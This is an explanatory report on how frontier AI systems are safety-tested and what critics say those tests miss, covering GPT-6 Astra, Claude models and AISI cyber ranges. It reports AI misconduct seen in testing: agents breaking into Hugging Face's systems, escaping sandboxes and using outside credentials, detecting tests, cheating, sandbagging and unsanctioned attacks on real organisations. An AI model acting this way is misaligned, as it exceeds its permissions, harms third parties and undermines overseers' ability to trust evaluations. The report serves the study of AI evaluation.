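# What safety evaluations of frontier AI systems leave out: power, developer incentives and deployment context

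## How frontier AI systems are tested for safety

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, such as the newest versions of OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude. Developers test each system before release to see whether it could help someone do serious harm, for instance by writing a cyberattack, and whether it might do harm that nobody asked for. The developer publishes the results with the product in a report called a system card, and also uses them to decide whether to release the system, to whom and with which restrictions. Other organisations, including non-profits and government institutes, also run some tests. Critics object that this testing leaves out the setting in which people use a system, the incentives of the company that builds it and the power it gives those who control it.

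### Models and systems

A model is the trained network, a very large file of numbers called weights. A system is a model together with the instructions, tools, interface and safeguards around it. For example, Anthropic sells one model as two systems, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Fable is open to everyone and has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of those safeguards for people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted. Their November 2026 successors follow the same pattern. When Fable 5.2 blocks a cybersecurity request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Testing the model alone therefore gives an idea of the most that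 anyone could get out of it, while testing the system comes closer to what an ordinary user encounters.

Testers also have to choose which copy of the model to test. Developers save copies throughout training, called checkpoints or snapshots, and may also keep a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. Anthropic takes the results in its card from final snapshots unless it states otherwise, but outside testers do not always get those. The commentator thezvi notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI systems work on their own, received an early version of the 5.2 model that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. This probably made the test stricter, whereas a weaker early copy would have made it less strict.

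### GPT-6 Astra, from checkpoint to release

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a convenient model to follow through the process, because the company published its findings in stages. On 7 August 2026, while Astra was still in internal testing, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. The word comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. This is a safety framework, a developer's published policy on which test results call for which safeguards. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

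- With no human help, it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about) of every severity in many well-protected critical systems.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, when someone gives it no more than a general goal.

To settle the matter, OpenAI ran more dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can help cause serious harm. The company's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes one in which experts had Astra look for flaws in a hardened web browser. The model found previously unknown flaws and combined them into a single attack. When the browser opened a prepared file, the attack escaped the sandbox, the sealed-off area where a browser runs code from the internet, and ran commands on the computer itself.

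OpenAI also used a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets researchers compare models. In ExploitBench, the model has to write working exploits for known vulnerabilities. Astra scored 100%. A perfect score raises the question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers claim it measures. Astra could have seen the vulnerabilities in its training data, in which case the score would partly reflect recall rather than skill at writing exploits. OpenAI shared this concern, so it built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra again did far better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which supported the first result, and it discovered and used two zero-days in the process. On 1 September OpenAI classed Astra as Critical, the first model to which it had given that label.

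Alignment evaluations test how a model tends to behave, for example whether it deceives people or exceeds its instructions. In July, some of OpenAI's agents (models that act through tools over many steps) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test named ExploitGym. OpenAI then took the hardest tasks from that test, including some with no solution, and added a "honeypot", a tempting but forbidden target in the surrounding infrastructure. A model fails if it goes for the target instead of the task. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Both models were tested without the safeguards of the public product.

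Construct validity is harder to establish here than with the exploits, since a model may leave a trap alone because it has recognised it as one. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found signs that Astra was aware of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort. Anthropic met the same difficulty when it placed its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, but according to Help Net Security it also expressed suspicion that it was being tested more often than earlier Claude models did. Better behaviour and better detection of tests could each explain part of the drop. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI amended it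 to stress that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

In red-teaming, people or programs act as attackers. Much of it consists of jailbreaks, prompts meant to get help that the model has learned to refuse. For Astra, OpenAI used automated attackers that converse with the model and adapt to each answer. The attackers get *n* attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Even a model that withstands a single attack 99% of the time would withstand a hundred in a row only about 37% of the time (0.99<sup>100</sup>), if the attacks were independent. The attackers were also quite different from those OpenAI had used in training, so familiarity alone could not explain a good result. As with the honeypot, OpenAI tested the model without the classifiers, the automated filters that make the finished product harder to jailbreak.

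A developer's own staff are the first to use a new model, so OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats internal deployment as a separate stage between research and external deployment. Astra had to pass alignment evaluations and go through a period of restricted use before OpenAI made it widely available to employees as a coding agent. The company had also halted some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, and it held back a large training run until 28 August.

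OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after announcing the Critical rating. Under the framework, that rating raised the standard for safeguards but did not forbid a release, and OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards met the standard. The company initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. It published the system card on the day of release and has revised it several times since. On 22 September, for instance, it changed Astra's scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, because it had misconfigured the test.

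Safety frameworks cover other dangers in the same way. In November OpenAI rated a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, as High for AI self-improvement, the first model it had released at that level, according to the card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. It judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1, meaning the model could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It also judged that the model fell short of CB-2, which concerns replacing the rare experts needed to develop new weapons, though it acknowledged some uncertainty. Such ratings are judgements based on a body of evidence, and people dispute whether they constrain a company that wants to release a model.

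### Who runs the tests

Developers do most of the testing. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house, where its staff could also examine the training data, the internal workings of the model and records of its use within the company.

Third-party evaluators bring specialised knowledge and share fewer habits with the people who built the model. Some are non-profits, such as METR and SecureBio, which assesses what models can do in biology. Others are commercial, such as Gray Swan, which builds automated attack tools and worked with OpenAI on Astra's resistance to prompt injection. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document to redirect an agent that reads it. Governments also have their own institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Forkast reports that Astra carried out supply-chain attacks in AISI's simulated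 environments, where it wrote malicious code, created fake identities and pushed malware into software repositories.

Outside evaluators can usually send prompts to the model for a limited time. Anthropic gives them versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both, and they can learn more about what the model could do if misused from the version without it. Time often limits evaluators more than access does. Several have adopted a voluntary standard, AEF-1, under which an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with Astra, and that SecureBio, which had already narrowed its assessment, got four. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another non-profit, told NPR that outside evaluators often have only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. No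 law requires developers to do better; the European Union's AI Act recommends outside evaluation for large developers but does not require it. In September, Anthropic announced an embedded assessment in which evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture will have access similar to that of employees.

### Where the criticism comes from

Before the current safety tests existed, critics were already complaining that tests of AI measure less than people think they do. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) made this complaint about benchmarks for broad abilities such as "language understanding". Its title comes from a children's book in which Grover, from Sesame Street, visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. He walks through oddly chosen rooms, including one for carrots, until he opens a door marked "Everything Else"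 and finds himself outdoors.

Raji and colleagues argue that a general benchmark contains a finite set of items, chosen for reasons that have little to do with representing the whole. ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, was used to test object recognition in general, yet 45% of the images in its 2011 version came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. For GLUE, a set of English-language tasks, researchers collected 30 proposals by informally surveying colleagues, then filtered them largely on practical grounds such as licensing. A high score on GLUE can therefore show that a model handles the tasks in GLUE, but not that it understands language. How high a score needs to be also depends on the use. Raji and colleagues quote the researcher Kiri Wagstaff, who noted that 80% accuracy might be enough for classifying irises, but that anyone who intends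 to eat a mushroom would want perhaps 99% or more.

"AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark" recommends keeping benchmarks but tying each one to a concrete task and context. For broader questions, it recommends audits, adversarial tests, error analysis, and separate results for different groups of people. Adding more tasks to a general benchmark would still not make it cover everything.

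They wrote more about ability than safety, but they warned that companies cite benchmark scores as evidence of how a product will perform in use. Their argument came to apply to safety as well once developers and regulators began to rely on benchmarks for assurance. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviewed about 100 critical publications for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and built on the 2021 definition of a benchmark. It notes that under the AI Act, benchmarks are used in deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risk. The review also found problems of construct validity. It cites evidence that scores on safety benchmarks rise with general capability, so a developer could present an ordinary improvement as progress on safety.

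The 2021 argument applies mainly to reassuring results, such as an untouched honeypot or a threshold not reached, because these have to hold in situations outside the test. It applies less to a result such as a working attack on a browser, which proves that the model can produce one, however narrow the test.

Critics of today's safety tests name three more specific omissions. The first is deployment context, meaning who uses a system, for what, and with which tools and institutions around it. Anthropic, for example, measured Mythos 5.1's skill at influence campaigns on simulated targets and called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated. Some researchers therefore propose evaluation in three layers, covering the model, its users and society. The second omission is the developer's incentives. OpenAI earns money from Astra, yet it wrote the Critical threshold and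 decided that its own safeguards were good enough for release. The third is power concentration, a shift of economic, political or military control towards a small group that others cannot check. None of the seven areas of testing in Anthropic's card covers the advantage that organisations with access to Mythos gain over those without it, or the influence that Anthropic gains by choosing which organisations get access.

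## The case for testing the model itself

Today's safety tests largely follow the outline in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023). The paper asked developers to test whether a model is capable of causing extreme harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or the outbreak of a war between states, and whether it is inclined to do so. Thirteen of the 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, so the plan came mostly from the companies that would have to carry it out.

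The case for testing the model itself starts from the fact that training produces a model's abilities without developers choosing them one by one, and some come as a surprise. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could improve its performance significantly. If people cannot work out a model's abilities from its design, they have to test for them, much as regulators rely on tests of new drugs, cars and airliners.

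### Why start with the model

Some catastrophes require a skill that very few people have, and a model that lacks the skill cannot supply it. If a harm *H* can come about through the model only when it has capability *C*, then P(*H*) ≤ P(*C*), whatever the users intend and however the company sells the product. Evidence that the model lacks the capability therefore lowers the upper limit on that risk. Shevlane and colleagues also reason in the other direction, arguing that a developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular context, and in 2024 AISI published a template for "inability" arguments, the part of a safety case that shows a system has no offensive cyber capabilities.

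Inability arguments only help while models fail the tests. OpenAI has rated Astra's cyber skills Critical, so it cannot use one there and has to rely on safeguards and on evidence about how the model behaves. Developers can still use the argument for thresholds that models have not reached, such as Anthropic's CB-2 threshold for new weapons, if the tests are good enough.

Testers can also examine a model before anyone outside the company can use it. Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to begin earlier, by testing smaller models to forecast what a planned one could do, and then test at regular intervals during training. If a result was worrying, the developer would still have time to find the cause, change the training or settle for a weaker model. Early testing matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A developer cannot withdraw such a model or stop people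 from removing its safeguards, as AISI points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, so a dangerous capability discovered after release stays available permanently.

A fixed test makes it possible to compare models over time. On its collection of short cyber tasks, AISI gives every model the same limit of 2.5 million tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. It then estimates the length of task, in human expert time, that the model completes 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this length doubled every 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026. METR's data on software tasks gave a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. AISI also measured how long open-weight models take to match closed models' earlier results, and in July 2026 put the lag at four to seven months. A study of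 how particular companies use AI could not produce such a figure, which defenders can use as a rough estimate of how long they have before attackers get the same skills without safeguards.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the commercial evaluator Irregular, is another like-for-like comparison. Irregular gave GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra the same challenges on real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on Easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on Medium ones and from 17% to 39% on Hard ones, while neither model solved any Elite challenges. The older model did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, so the labels may be a poor guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model, but the comparison between the two models does not depend on them.

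Outsiders need the test as well as the score to repeat a result. The Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab built *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open set of simulated networks and scoring tools, for this reason. But developers can train on public tests, by accident or on purpose. Shevlane and colleagues compare doing so on purpose to the Volkswagen emissions scandal and suggest that evaluators keep some tests private.

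Supporters also begin with the model because nobody could test every setting in which people use it. The same model may draft letters, tutor children and maintain a bank's software, and customers find uses that the developer did not foresee. When Shevlane and colleagues wrote, the EU's draft AI Act singled out certain applications as "high-risk". They replied that a sufficiently dangerous model could pose risks "even in seemingly low-risk domains". For example, someone could ask a homework helper for malicious code, if the underlying model can write it. Shevlane and colleagues still wanted regulators to assess the domain as well as the model.

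This reasoning is more convincing for capabilities than for behaviour. A model takes its capabilities into every setting, but it may behave well in one and badly in another, so the number of settings is a problem for alignment evaluations too. Shevlane and colleagues accepted that researchers cannot simulate every scenario. They proposed using AI systems to write a wide range of tests, concentrating on situations likely to expose bad behaviour, and studying how behaviour carries over from one setting to another.

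Supporters also see an advantage in a narrow remit. People with opposed views on AI policy can agree on whether a model broke into a test network, and a government can publish the result without first deciding how much power AI companies should have. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI says its mission is to give governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". When the report came out in December 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said the report "is not intended to make policy recommendations". AISI also depends on voluntary collaboration with OpenAI and Anthropic, which gives it a practical reason to avoid political fights with them. The benefit to AISI's credibility is plausible but hard to measure, and ministers can change the remit, so keeping it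 narrow does not remove politics altogether.

### Five steps and their assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, worked out from the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind how a developer is supposed to get from test results to a decision about future models. Both authors were at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, and they are much less confident in the procedure than the companies are. It has five steps, each of which needs at least one assumption:

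1. Evaluators list the ways in which a future model could cause harm. They have to assume that the list is complete, including routes that a model might notice and people would miss.
2. They choose precursor capabilities, skills that a model should acquire before it acquires the dangerous one. This assumes that the dangerous skill cannot appear without them. A model will probably manage basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door, but there is no good general method for establishing such an order.
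3. They design proxy tasks to reveal the precursor. The assumption here is that a model that fails the proxy task also lacks the precursor. If the model could do the dangerous thing by some other route, failing the task would be no reassurance.
4. They try to get the model to do the tasks, which researchers call elicitation. They assume that they have brought out the model's full ability, if necessary with extra training or better tools.
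5. If the model ever shows the precursor, the developer stops development or deployment until it has sufficient precautions in place. This assumes a wide enough gap between precursor and danger, and frequent enough tests, for someone to notice in time. Both could arrive together if the same underlying change produces them.

The procedure also relies on forecasting. Evaluators have to track everything that makes models more capable, including data, algorithms and computing power, and correctly predict what it will lead to. In 2024 Barnett and Thiergart found no track record of such predictions. If a model already exists, evaluators can test it directly for the dangerous capability, which removes some of the guesswork.

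How well the assumptions hold depends on who might do the harm. If the worry is that people will misuse the model, evaluators only need to be better than the likely attackers at spotting threats and eliciting skills. They can have an advantage, such as access to a version of the model without safety training. They lose it if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them, and a government's hackers might outdo them anyway. If the worry is that the model will act on its own, evaluators would have to find the limit of what it can do, and the model might underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Barnett and Thiergart see no way at present to justify the assumptions about threats, proxy tasks and elicitation in that case. They consider the assumptions about precursors and the gap unjustified in either case.

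They therefore propose that regulators require developers to publish and justify their assumptions, with outside experts reviewing the justifications. Development of high-risk systems would stop if the justifications were inadequate. A regulator who applied this rule strictly would have to halt frontier development, because by the authors' own account nobody can currently justify several of the assumptions.

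### What a success and a failure prove

If a model breaks into a test computer, evaluators know it can do at least that much under the test conditions. A failure does not establish an upper limit on its capability, because the evaluators may have used the wrong prompt, poor tools or too small a budget.

Barnett and Thiergart's *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes how GPT-4 Turbo's results on the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark changed with its scaffold, the software that supplies a model with tools and organises its work. The model first exploited 5% of the benchmark's buffer overflows, a common type of memory flaw. When a different team gave it a new scaffold, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when it had several attempts. AISI found a smaller effect of the same kind in 2026. GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest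 tasks in AISI's collection under the usual token limit, and all six when the limit was removed.

Evaluators can also miss a capability by chance. A model that succeeds on 26% of attempts has about a one in twenty chance of failing ten independent attempts in a row (0.74<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.05), and an attacker who can make many attempts may need only one success. If skilled evaluators search for a long time and find nothing, that is still some evidence that a less skilled criminal would fail with the same model and similar tools, but it is much weaker evidence that the criminal would fail with next year's tools.

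Successes need checking too, because a model that cheats may have shown a different skill from the one the evaluators wanted to measure. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The asymmetry also applies to alignment evaluations such as OpenAI's honeypot test, where a model's misbehavior is stronger evidence than its good behavior.

### AISI's 32-step attack

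Since a model's successes are stronger evidence than its failures, supporters can point above all to tests in which a model carries out something close to a real attack. AISI began with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model exploits a weakness in a system to find a hidden piece of text. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that AISI moved on to cyber ranges, which are simulated networks, because the challenges were unrealistic, were not complex enough and gave a poor picture of how defenders monitor their systems. The challenges were also becoming easy for models. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on AISI's expert-level challenges. No model could complete any of these before April 2025.

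AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four separate sections. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens. AISI scores it by the number of steps it completes, so even an unfinished attack receives a score.

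AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 runs. It averaged 22 steps over all its runs, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had completed the attack in 6 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer checkpoint also completed 3 of 10 runs on "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial control systems. The earlier checkpoint had failed Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary office computers on the way, so AISI had rightly warned against concluding that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

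By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell from the score whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

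AISI concluded that Mythos Preview can at least attack a small, vulnerable and weakly defended company network by itself, once someone has given it access. The range had no active defenders or defensive software, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. A real intruder who triggers an alarm at step 5 may never reach step 6, so 6 out of 10 is not an estimate of how often the model would succeed against a real company. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also calls for tests with active defenders.

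AISI has since dealt with some of these objections. It spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Its machines have automated protection, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) confirms that the builders planted no route for an attacker to find. GPT-6.2 Astra still solved it in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had led on The Last Ones, never solved it. The older range had evidently become too easy to show how far apart the strongest models were.

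Zero Energy still falls well short of a real company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the main differences. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was monitoring the network or responding to the attack, and there were no real users or cloud services. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal systems earlier than intended. The result therefore shows what they can do from inside the network, not from the intended starting point, and AISI plans to test both in the next version. The test did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which would require trials with people.

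Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But based on the security practices his agency commonly encounters, he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* adds that he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. His estimate combines a test of the model with knowledge of real company networks, which the test could not have provided.

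### What supporters concede

Shevlane and colleagues called model evaluation necessary but "not sufficient". They expected evaluators to overlook some threats and hidden abilities, and they thought a model might behave well because it detected that it was being tested. They also warned that too much faith in the results could lead a company to release a risky model. So they wanted developers to keep monitoring a model after release and to run new tests when users did something unexpected with it.

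The tests can themselves cause harm. Publishing a result might show attackers what is possible, or prompt a competitor to rush a release and spend less time on safety. Shevlane and colleagues also worried that models might do damage during a test, and this has since happened to AISI. In 2026 it disclosed that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations", and it later investigated why Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack.

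Supporters also accept that some risks lie largely outside the model. Shevlane and colleagues considered "structural risks" important, meaning those that depend on how AI interacts with social, political and economic forces, but set them aside because testing a model reveals less about them. Barnett and Thiergart see a limited use for evaluations even for these risks, because tests of what AI can do may give early warning that it will replace certain jobs or concentrate power in companies or states.

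## The case that safety depends on the setting of use

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) see much tighter limits on what model testing can show than its supporters do. The two Princeton computer scientists argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying who is using it and in what circumstances. Their essay is mainly about misuse, which for them ranges from bioweapons to cheating on homework.

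### The phishing email

Suppose someone asks a model to write an email telling an employee that a project deadline is close and that she should open the attached file. This is ordinary office work if the attachment is a project plan, but if it is malware, the email is phishing, an attempt to trick someone into installing harmful software or giving up a password. The text can be identical in both cases, and the model never receives the attachment.

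The attacker can therefore get help without revealing anything suspicious. Because the malicious request looks the same as an honest one, the model has to treat them alike. It can help with both or refuse both, but refusing would also stop people from using it for marketing and most office correspondence. Better safety training would not solve this, because the model still would not know how its output will be used. The attacker doesn't need a jailbreak either, because the model can help without breaking a rule.

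Refusing a certain request from everyone is then worthwhile only if it prevents more harm than the benefit it denies honest users. If *p* is the share of people sending the request who mean harm, *h* the harm done when the model helps one of them, and *b* the benefit to each honest user, this means *ph* > (1 − *p*)*b*. Narayanan and Kapoor do not use this formula, but they reason similarly about sexual images made without the subject's consent. They first listed these as an exception to their argument, then corrected themselves when a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the subject has consented. They still think it reasonable for developers to block all nude images, because the loss to honest users is acceptable. Blocking all emails would be much harder to justify. They kept exceptions for material that is a problem however it is used, such as sexual images of children.

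Disinformation, like phishing, can be made with model output that is harmless on its own. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research finding that true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did. A propagandist could ask a model for accurate news summaries and add the misleading framing afterwards, so even a model that never wrote a false sentence could contribute to disinformation.

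They conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses stop phishing whether a person or a machine wrote the message. A company that hosts a model can also review the hundreds of requests an account has made, which reveal far more about the user's purpose than any single request does. Anthropic's vetting of Mythos customers follows this logic, since the company can check a customer's identity but can't build that check into the model's weights.

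### Weapons knowledge

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to biological weapons, where it is less convincing. They say that information about making pathogens is already on the internet, and that the hard parts are obtaining materials, growing cultures without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the pathogen. An attacker's questions about these steps would mostly concern ordinary biology. To be certain that a model could not help, a developer would have to make it refuse all bioengineering requests.

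A safeguard that stops most attackers is worth having, though, even if a patient one can get around it with innocent-looking questions. The potential harm is also much greater than with phishing. If helping one attacker would do a million times as much harm as helping one honest user does good, refusing is better if more than about one in a million people who ask intend harm. By that reasoning, developers can reasonably refuse a narrow set of dangerous requests even if nearly everyone who makes them is a legitimate scientist.

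The claim that the internet already provides the information can also stop being true with any new model. If Anthropic's CB-1 rating of Mythos 5.1 is right, the model gives people with a basic technical background help they would have struggled to find elsewhere, and Anthropic had to test the model to learn this.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a better point about what the tests should cover when they discuss an OpenAI study that compared people using a language model with people using only the internet. They consider the comparison an improvement on earlier work, but the study measured a few hours of searching for information. A real attacker would also need a laboratory, reagents and equipment. Controls on laboratory supplies can therefore lower the risk even if the model is highly capable, and testing the model does not measure how well those controls work.

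Narayanan and Kapoor also want evaluators to estimate marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what existing models and other technology already make possible. In 2024 they judged that open models added little risk by automating the search for software vulnerabilities. GPT-6 Astra has since found and exploited unknown flaws in a hardened browser, so evaluators need to redo the estimate, which requires testing what models can do. Narayanan and Kapoor allow for such testing, since they want red-teaming to give early warning of what attackers could do with the newest models, such as automating a whole attack from gathering information to hiding the traces. AISI's cyber ranges serve much the same purpose.

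Cullen O'Keefe replies in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Since Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions and see some use in red-teaming, the disagreement is mostly about which level to look at first. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also applies less to a model that does harm unprompted. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, for example, no malicious user had hidden the context from them.

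### Three layers of testing

Bad medical advice differs from misuse because nobody intends harm and the error is in the output. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude overreliance on such advice from their argument and agree that studying models makes sense in that case. But a wrong answer causes injury only if someone acts on it, so the harm also depends on people.

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) proposes evaluating each harm in three layers: capability, human interaction and systemic impact. The approach draws on system safety, a branch of engineering that studies how parts and people work together. Older methods examined each part separately and added up the results, which suited tightly controlled industrial processes but misses failures that arise when people use software in many different ways. The paper's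 detailed example is misinformation, which includes false medical advice.

At the capability layer, evaluators examine what the model produces. They might ask it a set of health questions and have doctors mark the answers, or check each statement against reference works. Medical knowledge changes, as it did during the Covid-19 pandemic, so the answer key can go out of date. Some checks establish only that a source supports the statement, not that the source is reliable. An error count also does not distinguish absurd advice that everyone would ignore from plausible advice that many would follow.

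At the human interaction layer, evaluators study people using the system. They could give volunteers a description of symptoms, let half consult the chatbot, and compare what the two groups decide to do. They could also watch patients and doctors use it in a clinic, because people often use a product in ways its designers did not intend. Weidinger and colleagues cite evidence that users more often believe systems that imitate how they speak. Testing the chatbot on a list of health questions would not reveal this effect. Controlled experiments are good at identifying causes but may not resemble real life. They are also slow and expensive, often use unrepresentative volunteers, and can be too small to detect rare harms.

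At the systemic layer, evaluators study effects on institutions and society. Patients might delay seeing a doctor or lose trust in health authorities, and false advice might spread to websites and reach people who never used the chatbot. A hospital could try the system in a closely monitored pilot. Researchers could also compare places with different levels of access to it, as others have done to study the effect of an AI system on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Separating the system's effects from other influences is difficult in such studies, and many produce results only after the system is in wide use.

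Evaluations at different layers can rank systems differently, as these invented figures show. Chatbot A gives false advice in 2% of conversations and users act on a tenth of it, which comes to 2,000 times in a million conversations. Chatbot B gives false advice in only 1%, but it is so persuasive that users act on 40% of it, or 4,000 times. If the errors were equally serious, B would do twice as much harm as A despite scoring better on an accuracy test.

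Evaluators can start on all three layers before release, for instance by studying the effects of similar technology. However, they had done much less work on the outer two when Weidinger and colleagues collected all the relevant evaluations they knew of up to 10 October 2023. *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023) reports that 85.6% of these concerned capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact. Three quarters of the evaluations tested text, only four tested audio and none tested video. Coverage was narrow even on popular subjects. Of 83 evaluations of how systems represent social groups, 17% were about associations between occupations and male or female gender, while traits such as age, religion and disability got little attention.

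That collection depended on what the researchers happened to know. For *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024) therefore searched academic databases, policy organisations' websites and the documents developers publish with their models. They reviewed more than 200 evaluations published between January 2018 and December 2023 and again found that most considered a model's outputs in isolation. Many of the same people worked on both surveys, so the second does not independently confirm the first. Both surveys also count a quick benchmark the same as a long hospital study and cover only work published up to 2023. They are good evidence that studies of users and society were scarce at that time, but they don't show how much effort went into each layer or how things stand now.

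### From a concept to a score

Adding layers does not help if the tests in them measure the wrong thing. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, compare the problem with measuring democracy or ideology. Nobody can observe these directly, and people disagree about what the words mean. The authors, most of them at Microsoft Research, adapt a framework from the political scientists Adcock and Collier that has four levels. Their main example is measuring how much a system's output demeans social groups:

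1. The background concept is everything that people might mean by demeaning text, about any group.
2. The systematized concept is an explicit definition. Researchers might choose women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, then list patterns of language that demean them, such as comparing a group to animals, objects or a disease. If *n*<sub>1</sub> to *n*<sub>k</sub> are the numbers of times each pattern appears in an output, the total is *n*<sub>1</sub> + *n*<sub>2</sub> + … + *n*<sub>k</sub>.
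3. The measurement instruments are the practical means of counting, such as trained annotators, written guidelines and a procedure for adding up their counts.
4. The measurements are the scores that researchers get when they apply the instruments to a sample of outputs.

Separating the levels lets people see what they disagree about. A disabled person with no technical training could object to the definition because it leaves out text that calls disabled people "inspirational". An auditor might accept the definition but find a bug that omits one of the patterns from the total. Researchers can also compare the scores with a measure of merely hostile text, and if the two nearly match, the test may be detecting rudeness.

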